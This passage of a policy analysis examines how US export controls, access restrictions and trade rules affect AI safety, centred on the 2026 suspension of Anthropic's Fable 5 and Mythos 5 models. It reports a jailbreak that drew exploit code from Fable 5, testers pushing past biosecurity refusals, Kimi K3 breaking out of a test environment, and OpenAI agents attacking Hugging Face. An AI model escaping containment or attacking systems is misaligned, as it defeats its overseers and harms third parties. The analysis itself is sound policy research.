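Security teams use AI to review code and find flaws before attackers do. US officials restricted Anthropic's Mythos models in 2026 and later allowed a limited return, according to eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI*. A team without access might use Z.ai's open-weight model, GLM-5.2, instead. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench and Mythos Preview scored 57.2%, so the team would probably miss flaws that Mythos could find. The team would also have to handle access controls, logging and monitoring itself.

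The government's restriction caused only part of this delay. Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview out of general release and offered it to selected organisations for defensive work, so most teams would have had to wait anyway. To estimate the harm from the restriction, an analyst would need to know which teams lost access because of it and which flaws they failed to fix before someone exploited them. Companies rarely publish either, so the harm is plausible but unproven, like the last links in the hospital case.

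### What the incident records can show

The AI Incident Database, a public collection run by a non-profit, gathers reports of harm and near misses, mostly from the news. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has a similar monitor that finds news stories automatically. Entries in the AI Incident Database name the alleged developer and the organisation that used the system, if the reports identify them. A reader can often work out a model's country of origin from these names, but not why the user chose that model. Attributing an incident to a trade measure would take a separate investigation, and nobody appears to have published one.

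Collections based on news reports are also bad at finding any harm in hospitals. If a doctor prescribes the wrong dose on DeepSeek's advice, the patient's notes may record an ordinary prescribing error. *Medical damage liability risk of medical AI* mentions no liability dispute so far from the hospital deployments. That could mean the models have done little harm, or that patients don't know when a model was involved. It's also unclear whom they could sue, since *Applications of DeepSeek in Medicine* describes responsibility for AI errors as unsettled between doctors, hospitals and developers.

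Cyberattacks leave better evidence of which model was used. Researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said in October 2026 that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. Around the start of that month, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks. According to press reports cited by the House committees, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

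These cases link real attacks to a model from a developer under chip controls, so they are better evidence of harm than any benchmark. However, they don't show that the controls led to the attacks. The House committees present the South Korean breaches as a warning about Chinese models and don't claim that US chip policy caused them. The attacker might also have used another open-weight model if DeepSeek had never published one, in which case the controls would have affected which model was used but not the harm.

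The records are also likely to be uneven between countries. Colville writes in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that neither American nor Chinese rules guarantee that the public learns of a serious AI incident. Since 2025, China has required companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, but not to the public. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their agents' attacks in 2026, but Colville found no comparable admission in Chinese developers' technical papers.

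This behaviour isn't confined to American models. The Chinese model Kimi K3 broke out of a test environment at the UK's AI Security Institute, though it didn't try to break into other companies' websites. Chinese developers disclose less, so a count of public incidents by country would probably make their models look safer than they are.

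## Rules that decide who may use, test or inspect a model

A chip control can affect a hospital patient only after several steps. Rules on who may use a finished model, test it for dangerous knowledge or read its source code can affect safety in fewer steps. Their effects ought to be easier to trace, but so far hardly anyone has measured them.

### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two versions. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. On 12 June Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

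The licence requirement came in an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. According to NewsTimes (2026), the requirement covered exports of the models to "any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". It included deemed exports, so it applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff.

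American customers needed no licence, but Anthropic shut off both versions for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Its other models stayed available.

On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and for its own foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. The department lifted the controls on both versions on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the letter.

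No court decided whether the order was lawful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, yet applied to every foreigner. The essay also gives reasons to doubt that using a model counts as an export. BIS has said that a release of technology must reveal the technology, and someone who types a prompt never sees the model's weights. The department could reply that a rival can copy a model's abilities by distillation. But the essay compares this to reverse-engineering a program, and BIS has not treated access to a finished program as a deemed export just because someone could reverse-engineer it.

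Legion, a legal-software company with developers in Canada, sued on 23 June. It dropped the case after the government withdrew the order (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*). The government may well use the same power again. In July, BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a congressional committee that companies now know the agency has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" (S&P Global, 2026).

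### The safety case for the order

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same underlying model, so only Fable 5's safeguards kept Mythos 5's abilities from the public. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around the safeguards. Using their prompts, the researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

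There may have been a second warning. News Anyway's *Legion Lawsuit Over Anthropic Models Tests US Export Control Power* (2026) relays a report that a UK government tester had claimed "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. Anthropic said nobody had found one. Attackers can use a jailbreak within hours, so an official who feared that someone would soon find one could reasonably take the model offline before studying the evidence.

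Chris McGuire, a former White House official who worked on AI and chips, thinks the danger is real and that models this powerful need regulation. But in ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, he called the administration's actions reactive and "fairly chaotic", and wanted public rules that companies could plan around.

After the order, Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The company says it blocks the bypass technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases, but the classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models for testing. The company might have fixed the bypass anyway after seeing Amazon's report, so it is uncertain how much the order contributed.

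### The case against it

Anthropic argues that the Amazon technique gave attackers nothing new. It tested other models and found that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tested could write the same exploit code, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5. If that is right, the order removed only one of many sources of the same help. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but it named the models, so anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the test.

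The government has published much less. Kessler told the committee that the order rested on an "evaluation of the risks" and that CAISI, which tests AI for the Commerce Department, is responsible for such assessments. He confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order beforehand. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. In a letter released by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), four members of Congress asked Lutnick for the technical evaluations and asked whether unrestricted models had the same abilities.

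Nationality is an odd test for access, whatever the evidence. If Anthropic had been able to check passports, an American criminal could have kept using the jailbreak while a British hospital's security team lost all access to the model.

James Lewis, writing for the think tank CEPA, objects that at least four other countries have hacking abilities equal or close to America's, so the order denied them little. His objection is fair for governments but weaker for criminals, who don't have an intelligence agency's tools and would gain more from a jailbroken model.

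Defenders also lost access to Mythos 5, which Glasswing's members had been using to look for flaws in their own software. According to Axios, America's allies were left with weaker cyber capabilities. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) argue that access to the best models is becoming part of national cyber defence, and that the United States has now shown it can withdraw that access in days, even from allies. They consider the danger mostly a future one, because most successful break-ins still exploit basic security failings.

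The immediate loss may also have been modest because finding flaws is no longer the slowest part of the work. TechInformed reports Anthropic's view that the constraint is now "verifying, disclosing, and patching" the flaws that such models find. A security team with a month's backlog of known flaws could spend 19 days fixing those. Teams that still had the earlier model, Mythos Preview, would also have lost less.

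### What researchers measured during the shutdown

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of the shutdown's effect on safety. The best study of those 19 days is about programmers' output.

*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) compares Fable 5 with Opus 4.8, the older Anthropic model that many Fable 5 users fell back on. Fable 5 scores 80.0% on a standard programming test, compared with 69.2% for Opus 4.8. The study counted pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) from users of Anthropic's programming tool, including people who had adopted Fable 5 and people who had not, through the model's release, shutdown and return. It excluded the weekend after the shutdown began and the day access returned, because code submitted then might have been written with the previous model.

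The study found no gain in output from the higher-scoring model, despite a gap of almost 11 points in benchmark scores. Any other explanation would require something that affected only Fable 5's users, starting on 12 June and stopping on 1 July. This is therefore one of the few results on the subject that meet the highest standard of evidence, although the study measured pull requests rather than safety. It still gives a reason for caution about safety claims that rest on benchmark scores.

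*Quantitative Analysis* (2026), published on a personal website, used OpenRouter traffic to track where users went. Anthropic's share fell from 20.7% in the week of Fable 5's release to 17.6% in the last week of June. The share of Z.ai, a Chinese developer, rose from zero to 6.7%, and the analysis concludes that Z.ai took most of what Anthropic lost.

Its daily numbers don't support that conclusion well. Z.ai's older model was already handling about 63 billion tokens a day in early June, or nearly 2% of the total rather than zero. On Monday 15 June, the first working day of the shutdown, Z.ai's traffic was 50 billion tokens, below its usual level. It jumped to 262 billion the next day, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.2. So users seem to have moved because a new model came out, although some might have ignored it if Fable 5 had still been available.

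The evidence on defence is better, though it comes from giving people access rather than taking it away. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) studied Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026. Companies with access to Mythos reported more flaws, with no detectable fall in the quality of the reports, and software vendors took no longer to fix them. Public reports of flaws can also help attackers, but exploitation did not rise to match, which is consistent with Mythos finding flaws before attackers did. The results also seem at odds with Anthropic's remark about the patching bottleneck, and suggest that a longer shutdown would have harmed defence.

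### What a study of safety would need

The June order has most of the features of a natural experiment, which is an event outside researchers' control that changes conditions for some people and not for others. The government chose the date, users had no warning, and access returned in stages. Approved American organisations got Mythos 5 back on 26 June while other Glasswing members were still waiting, so a researcher could compare how many serious flaws each group found and fixed in the following days. The comparison would be imperfect because officials chose which organisations to approve and may have favoured those with the strongest security teams.

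A study would need three sets of records:

- Anthropic's record of which organisations had access on which days.
- The organisations' own dates for finding, reporting and fixing each flaw. Public disclosures are a poor substitute because they can come out months later.
- Anthropic's logs of attempted misuse from 9 to 12 June, and of what the same accounts did with its other models afterwards. Without these, a study could count only the losses to defenders and would miss any attacks that the order prevented.

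Anthropic may have deleted the last set, the June logs, by mid-July unless it chose to keep them longer. Its policy is to retain customers' Fable 5 data for 30 days, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

Even with all the records, 19 days is too short to detect a change in serious harm. Suppose 1,000 organisations lost access, and each normally has a 1% chance of a major breach in a year. The expected number of breaches would be ten a year, or about half a breach in 19 days. If the shutdown doubled the risk, that would rise to about one, which no statistical method could distinguish from chance. Counts of flaws found and fixed are large enough to analyse, but they are only indirect measures of serious harm.

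The period before the order is also short, since Fable 5 had been out for only three days. The model came back with a different classifier, so a before-and-after comparison would mix the effect of the shutdown with the effect of the new classifier.

### Testing a model for weapons knowledge

Until 30 June the order also barred Anthropic's foreign employees from Fable 5, whose safeguards the company was trying to repair. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, say that up to 70% of technical staff at leading American laboratories are foreign-born, and conclude that such a ban excludes most of their engineers. They overstate the effect, because many people born abroad are now citizens or permanent residents, whom the order did not cover.

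Deemed-export rules had already been causing trouble for the safety tests that large developers run before releasing a model to check whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. Testers ask the model to design pathogen sequences, write laboratory protocols or talk through a plan, and record how easily they can get past its refusals. Many of the best experts are Canadian, British or from the European Union. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, explain how these experts' work can require a licence even if everyone involved is in the same office in San Francisco.

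BIS's Export Administration Regulations cover dual-use knowledge, such as unpublished methods for producing ricin or the 1918 influenza virus. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover military technology, including germs modified for use as weapons. Published science is exempt under both, but a company's confidential test results generally aren't. A model trained only on public papers may also combine them into something nobody has published.

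Suppose a Canadian biologist in San Francisco gets a model to write out an unpublished way of making ricin. If an American colleague sends her the full test report, US law treats this as an export to Canada. The colleague probably needs no licence, because BIS waives the requirement for certain biological technology going to the 43 countries of the Australia Group, which coordinates controls on chemical and biological weapons. If the report describes how to turn anthrax into a weapon, ITAR may apply instead. Their laboratory would then need the State Department's permission, because ITAR's exemptions for Canada, the UK and Australia exclude biological agents.

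An authorisation can take a month or more, while developers often try to finish their tests in a few weeks. A laboratory can therefore delay its release, use only American testers or risk breaking the law. American testers have a separate worry, because BIS forbids US citizens to do anything they know "may assist or benefit" the making of biological weapons. Bloomfield and colleagues think safety testing done in good faith falls outside that ban, but BIS hasn't said so.

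They propose that both agencies publish guidance confirming this and guarantee response times for licence applications. They also want a safe harbour, meaning an exemption for approved organisations that screen their staff, keep records for inspection and use experts from low-risk countries. A laboratory can already apply for a multi-year authorisation covering named people, so that it wouldn't need a new application for every model. This makes the problem seem more manageable for laboratories that plan ahead, but it helps less when a test turns up something unexpected and the laboratory needs a specialist quickly.

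The rules can also encourage testing. If a public model gives controlled information to a foreign user, its developer may be responsible for an illegal export, so developers have a good reason to test beforehand whether the model can produce such information.

It is hard to say which effect is larger. In October 2025 OpenAI told the White House that export controls were among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing" and asked for a general authorisation covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests. So at least one major developer considers the obstacle real, though companies tend to welcome any exemption. Bloomfield and colleagues give no example of a test that a laboratory cancelled or narrowed because of the rules. The mechanism is clear from the law, but its effect on the quality of testing is plausible and unproven. Laboratories could provide evidence by reporting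 how many foreign experts they left out of each test, and why.

### Source-code clauses

Trade agreements can restrict the inspectors themselves, through the source-code clauses that several have included since 2018. Source code is the human-readable instructions from which programmers build software, and governments wanted to stop other countries from making companies hand it over as the price of market access. Three clauses show how much the wording varies:

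| Agreement | What governments may not require | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| CPTPP, a Pacific trade pact, Article 14.17 | "transfer of, or access to, source code" as a condition of import, distribution, sale or use | Covers only mass-market software, and not software for critical infrastructure. Governments may order changes to code. |
| EU–Japan agreement, Article 8.73 | "transfer of, or access to, source code", with no mention of market access | Competition cases, intellectual-property enforcement, some government procurement |
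| USMCA, between the US, Mexico and Canada, Article 19.16 | The same as the CPTPP, plus any "algorithm expressed in that source code" | Regulators and courts may demand code for a "specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding" |

All three agreements also have general exceptions, such as for measures necessary to protect human life or health. A government that relies on one of these may have to persuade a trade panel that its measure was necessary.

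Critics of the clauses, including digital-rights groups, say they could stop a regulator from checking an AI system before it does harm. Under the USMCA, a regulator that suspects a particular product can demand its code. It is less clear that a government could require every developer to submit code before release, because a blanket requirement is hard to describe as a "specific" inspection. The CPTPP has no exception for investigations, so a regulator may not be entitled to read code that it can order a company to change. The EU–Japan clause could conflict with the EU's own AI Act, which lets authorities demand the source code of a high-risk system if other ways of checking it have failed. If a Japanese developer objected, the EU would probably have to rely on the general exceptions.

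Defenders of the clauses reply that AI audits seldom need source code. A modern model's behaviour depends mostly on its weights and training data, and the code that runs it may be short and fairly ordinary. CAISI, for instance, tested models for hijacking and jailbreaks by giving them instructions and observing what they did. On an ordinary reading, weights aren't source code, so a regulator could demand the weights or access to the running model without breaching any of the three clauses.

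The reply is strong for tests of behaviour but weaker for the software around a model, such as filters, logging and the program that controls which actions an AI agent may take, because an inspector may well want to read that code. The USMCA clause also mentions algorithms, so a company has some room to argue that it covers more than code. No trade panel has settled the question.

The United States used to promote these clauses and backed one in the e-commerce talks at the World Trade Organization (WTO). In October 2023 it withdrew its support for that clause and for proposals on the free flow of data. The US Trade Representative's office said that many countries were reconsidering their approach to source code and data, and that it wanted to leave room for the debate. The clause in the USMCA stayed in force.

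The WTO negotiators published an agreed text in July 2024, without the support of the United States. Its supporters then asked to add it to the WTO's rules, which requires every member's consent, and India was among those that objected. The text covers matters such as electronic signatures and customs duties on digital transmissions. It has no source-code clause, so even if it takes full effect, it won't limit what an AI regulator can inspect in the way the regional agreements might.

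No source-code clause is publicly known to have blocked an AI audit. A company would have to cite the clause to refuse an inspection under it, so an open refusal would be easy to trace. But few regulators have had the power to demand AI source code for long, so companies have had few occasions to refuse. The clauses could also have a less visible effect earlier, if officials drop an inspection requirement from a draft law because their trade lawyers object. Researchers could look for that in drafting records and in trade ministries' advice to other departments, where governments release them.

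## How controls change the conduct of rival developers and states

People who defend chip controls as a safety measure mainly argue that the controls give American developers more time. If China is far enough behind, those developers can slow down and make their most powerful models safe before anyone overtakes them. Critics answer that the controls make China hurry and leave both governments less willing to agree on limits. Both effects on safety are indirect, because they depend on how developers and governments respond.

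### The lead-time argument

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk that if the United States and China were level at every stage, both would have good reason to keep going, and opponents of an American safety law could rightly say that it would let China jump ahead. If the United States were two years ahead, he said, it might spend six months making its own systems safe and still be in front. It could also stay ahead by speeding up, but that would leave less time for care. Holding China back would widen the gap without reducing that time. Amodei admitted that the plan "may be futile". Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail*, an earlier essay, had also said that "every month of lead will matter for safety too."

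The argument has three premises: the controls preserve the American lead, a leader with a larger lead uses part of it to do more safety work, and the extra work lowers risk. If any of them is false, the controls don't improve safety in this way.

### Whether the controls preserve the lead

America's advantage in chips is large. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper, cites an analysis projecting that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027, measured in total processing performance. The paper argues that tighter controls and a crackdown on distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic in the Senate, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap.

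The US lead over China is now much shorter than the two years in Amodei's example. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six or seven months behind, so spending six months on safety would leave the US at most one month ahead.

Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, told a House committee that the controls would work only if the government closed the loopholes Chinese buyers had used. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) doubts that any lead in AI can last, because the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. But a small difference in scores can still represent months of work, and neither his figures nor Anthropic's show what the gap would have been without the controls.

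### Whether a leader spends its lead on safety

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company needs as its models become more capable, is the closest thing to a written commitment. In earlier versions, Anthropic pledged to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate. It dropped that pledge in the February 2026 version. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

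This gives the second premise some support, since Anthropic made its willingness to pause depend on the size of its lead. But saying it won't pause without a lead doesn't commit it to pausing if it has one. The competitor could also be American, and chip controls aimed at China don't widen Anthropic's lead over OpenAI.

Amodei's answer in 2025 was that a single law can bind every American developer. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed more than a law:

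1. Every leading developer admits outside evaluators, with access like that of employees.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. That lets outsiders check its conduct but doesn't require it to delay anything by a set number of months.

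In the essay, Amodei also called on the US government to keep advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines out of China, and to act against smuggling and remote access (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). He had been less worried about remote access in 2025, because a supplier can cut off rented chips at once. He now accepts that the size of the American lead limits how far democracies can slow down (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). A wider lead would therefore allow a longer delay. But he also wants the lead to be "as large as possible" (NDTV, *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*), and slowing down would reduce it.

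American developers may be able to slow down somewhat for safety without losing much of their lead. ChinaTalk's analysis points out that Chinese developers learn from American models after their release. If American developers held each new model back for six months, Chinese developers would also wait six months longer to learn from it, and the gap might hardly change. Limits on American computing power, or on the use of AI in research, would reduce the lead more. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that concrete safety demands would set American developers back by perhaps 1% to 2% in the race, against a tenfold advantage in computing power. If that is right, they can already do most of what safety campaigners ask for and stay ahead. A bigger lead would matter mainly for measures that slow them much more, such as a long pause.

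Others doubt that the leaders want to slow down at all. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic is winning the commercial race and preparing to go public. He doesn't trust the industry to regulate itself.

Governments may be just as reluctant. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, after supporters warned that America would lose the race to China without it. Abiri treats the ban, which never became law, as typical of a habit of giving up safety rules for speed. In September 2026 President Trump called efforts to slow AI development a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). A politician who sees the lead itself as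 the goal will want to keep it however wide it gets. This weakens one possible defense of the controls, that politicians talk this way because the lead is narrow.

Trailing developers sometimes make time for safety too. Z.ai was behind the American developers when it held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks of testing. No study has compared how much safety work developers do when their lead is large and when it is small, so the second premise is plausible but unproven.

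### Whether the extra time lowers risk

Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because models were then too weak to show the behaviour that worries him. Current models do show it, so researchers can now study it. He believes even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

Cybersecurity provides the best evidence that a lead in AI gives defenders time to repair software before attackers have the same tool. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Mythos Preview, before any Chinese developer had an equivalent. The company says Firefox's developers then fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. Anthropic is describing its own product, but the study of Project Glasswing also found that members with access to the model reported more flaws.

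It is a big step from there to loss of control. Programmers know what a fixed bug looks like, whereas nobody has an agreed test for whether a system more capable than its makers will stay under their control. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think that research could take decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that favours an international halt, and they rated four possible futures:

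| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US government project that relies on its lead | High | Low | High | High |
| Private development with light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Mutual threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The second scenario draws partly on Amodei's writings. Compared with light regulation, the two researchers rate it safer against misuse, no safer against loss of control, and more likely to lead to war. These ratings are their judgement, and they think the default outcome is catastrophe. Someone who expects safety research to go well would rate the scenarios differently. But the ratings show that the third premise depends mainly on whether the necessary work takes months or decades.

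### The rivalry argument

The opposing argument is that Chinese leaders take the controls as proof that the United States wants to hold their country back. In this account, they put more money into domestic chips and press developers to catch up, and the developers skimp on safety to save time. The leaders also come to distrust American safety proposals, so the two governments find it harder to agree on limits.

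Chinese officials and commentators responded to Amodei's essay with distrust. China's foreign ministry warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". As Stan reports, the commerce ministry treated the essay as evidence of American policy, although Amodei holds no public office. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei wants China's cooperation while trying to cut off its supply of chips. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University, pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

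Some Western critics agree. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that hostility towards China helps create the danger Amodei warns of. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants.

A government that loses from a policy will denounce it whether or not it makes AI more dangerous, so official complaints are weak evidence about safety. An analyst who finds controls and hostility together also can't assume that the controls came first. China launched its Made in China 2025 strategy and its national chip fund years before the AI chip controls, as Anthropic's paper notes. The rivalry also helped cause the controls. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* says the Biden administration's policy came partly from a belief that the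 first country to reach artificial general intelligence would gain irreversible dominance.

Silicon Ranch's *Export Controls Are AI Safety* defends the controls against the policy writer Zilan Qian, who argues that calling them "AI safety" alienates the Chinese researchers whom Americans want to work with. Silicon Ranch accepts that the controls create winners and losers and that Americans shouldn't expect Chinese colleagues to support them. But the essay argues that separate organisations can handle containment and cooperation, that some joint work on safety frameworks has succeeded under the controls, and that Chinese companies have their own reasons to avoid a catastrophe. It concedes that holding back Chinese frontier models hampers engagement unnecessarily. It suggests restricting chip sales while giving Chinese companies broad, monitored access to cloud computing, which is nearly the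 opposite of what BIS did in November 2026.

An agreement to limit AI's ability to improve itself would be difficult even without chip controls. Amodei's model for one is SALT, the Cold War talks that capped nuclear missiles. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* objects that satellites could count missiles, but nobody outside a data centre can tell whether its chips are training a successor model or answering users' questions. Barnett and Scher see chip monitoring as one way to enforce a halt. If the controls lead China to build a separate chip supply, that monitoring could become harder, because fewer of the world's chips would come from companies that the United States and its allies can regulate.

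### China's controls on minerals

China has responded to several American and allied measures with export controls of its own. In July 2023, days after the Netherlands published its controls on chipmaking machines, China announced licence requirements for gallium and germanium, metals used in electronics and optical equipment. It banned exports of both to the United States on 3 December 2024, the day after BIS announced tighter controls on equipment and memory. In October 2025 it announced broad controls on rare earths, soon after BIS extended its Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms. Each government suspended its latest measures under a truce that autumn.

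The timing leaves little doubt that China was retaliating, although tariffs were also in dispute. Its rare-earth licensing rules of April 2025 followed new American tariffs rather than a chip rule. The rivalry argument is still right that controls provoke countermeasures, but a ban on gallium doesn't show that a Chinese developer tested its next model less carefully.

The countermeasures affect the first premise of the lead-time argument more clearly, because they give China a way to weaken the controls. According to NDTV, the Trump administration held off on tougher action against smuggling in Southeast Asia and on blacklisting companies accused of distillation. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told the outlet that Washington "has to tread carefully" because Beijing can cut off rare earths. American data centres also depend on Chinese components. But this leverage has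 limits, as BIS still required licences in November for chips going to four Southeast Asian countries and restricted remote access.

### The dialogue of September 2026

On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. China called the talks simply an AI dialogue, and the chip controls stayed in force.

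Controls have not made talks between the United States and China impossible, as the strongest version of the rivalry argument claims they would. The two countries held a first AI dialogue in 2024 under the controls, though Amodei understood that the Chinese side had shown little interest. Without the controls, the governments might still have agreed on more than a channel for reporting incidents, which doesn't limit what anyone builds.

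The dialogue isn't good evidence for the other side either. Anthropic says in its paper that engagement works best when the United States has a large lead, but China agreed to talk when its models were only months behind. The incidents that summer, including the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face, are a more likely cause. In 2025 Amodei had said that really compelling evidence of danger might change the two governments' behaviour. The incidents may have begun to do that, whatever the size of the lead.

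The next exchange was due by November, the month BIS restricted remote access. Whether the talks continue after that rule will be better evidence of the effect of controls than the fact that the talks began.

### What race models add

A formal race model must specify what each side wants and what it can do. *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is the standard starting point. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed level of capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

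A team gets 1 if it wins without a disaster, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams and both know that the leader is ahead by a gap *g*. To overtake, the follower has to cut its safety to just below *s* − *g*, which is then roughly its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking pays if *s* − *g* is greater than (1 − *e*)*s*, or in other words if *s* is greater than *g*/*e*. So the most safety the leader can choose without tempting the follower is:

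*s* = *g* ÷ *e*, up to a maximum of 1

In the formula, the lead-time argument is that controls raise the gap, *g*, and the rivalry argument is that they raise enmity, *e*. In an invented example, a gap of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5 allow a safety level of 0.4, so the risk of disaster is 60%. If a control widens the gap to 0.3 and enmity doesn't change, the risk falls to 40%. If enmity also rises to 1, the risk is 70%, higher than before the control. The result therefore depends on whether enmity stays constant as the gap widens. If enmity rises, the control lowers risk only if it increases the gap by a larger proportion.

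The paper's simplified model assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, but a trailing developer's open-weight model can also do harm. In the paper's model, teams take more risks when they know more about each other's capabilities, which complicates proposals for the two countries to build trust by sharing information.

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), by Mckay Jensen, Nicholas Emery-Xu and Robert Trager, presents a later model that deals with computing power directly. Developers divide their spending between safety and performance, and the price of computing power varies. In the numerical solutions, a large enough subsidy to one developer could bring the risk of disaster as close to zero as desired. Subsidising a developer much more concerned about safety than its rivals usually reduced the risk, but subsidising one only somewhat more concerned often increased it.

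The result applies only loosely to export controls, which raise one side's costs instead of subsidising the other. It still suggests that a wider gap is more likely to help if the leader is far more careful than the follower. American developers publish more safety tests than Chinese ones, but GLM-5.2's results suggest that the difference in safeguards varies by model.

The New Indian Express describes another two-player model, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which the harm from losing control can exceed the benefit of winning. In one outcome, the leader pauses and the follower sprints to catch up, which is the risk for a leader that uses its lead to work on safety. According to the newspaper, that outcome ends when the follower becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. Information about incidents would then be more useful than another chip rule,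 but the result depends on how the model represents chips and fear.

### Observations that would separate the arguments

Many events fit both arguments. Chinese investment in chips, angry statements and continued American progress would all be likely whichever was right. The two arguments differ more clearly about what should follow a measure such as the November 2026 rule:

| What to observe | If the lead-time argument is right | If the rivalry argument is right |
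|---|---|---|
| American developers' testing before release | Longer as the gap widens | No longer than before |
| Chinese developers' testing before release | Little change | Shorter, especially at firms that lost chips |
| American safety laws | Pass more easily as the lead grows | Still fail on the ground that China would catch up |
| Talks with China | Continue, with more specific commitments | Stall or shrink after each new control |

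Both columns can be partly right. American developers might test their models for longer and Chinese developers for less time, and the net effect would depend on whose models were more dangerous.

The easing of controls in January 2026, when BIS began considering H200 sales, is a weak test of whether controls cause hostility. If they do, easing them should improve relations, but China blocked imports of the chip, so the easing changed little in practice.

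The most useful record would be the dates on which each developer finished training a model, started safety tests and released it. Researchers could then compare testing times at Moonshot with those at Chinese companies that own their chips. They would have to allow for incidents, since an attack like the one on Hugging Face could make every developer test for longer, regardless of its lead.

In his second essay on pacing the frontier, Amodei proposes principles for a law, including mandatory testing and a speed limit on AI that improves itself (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). If Congress takes up such a law, the debate will show whether legislators treat the American lead as time they can use for these measures or as a reason to vote against them.

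## Predicting effects with causal chain analysis and economic models

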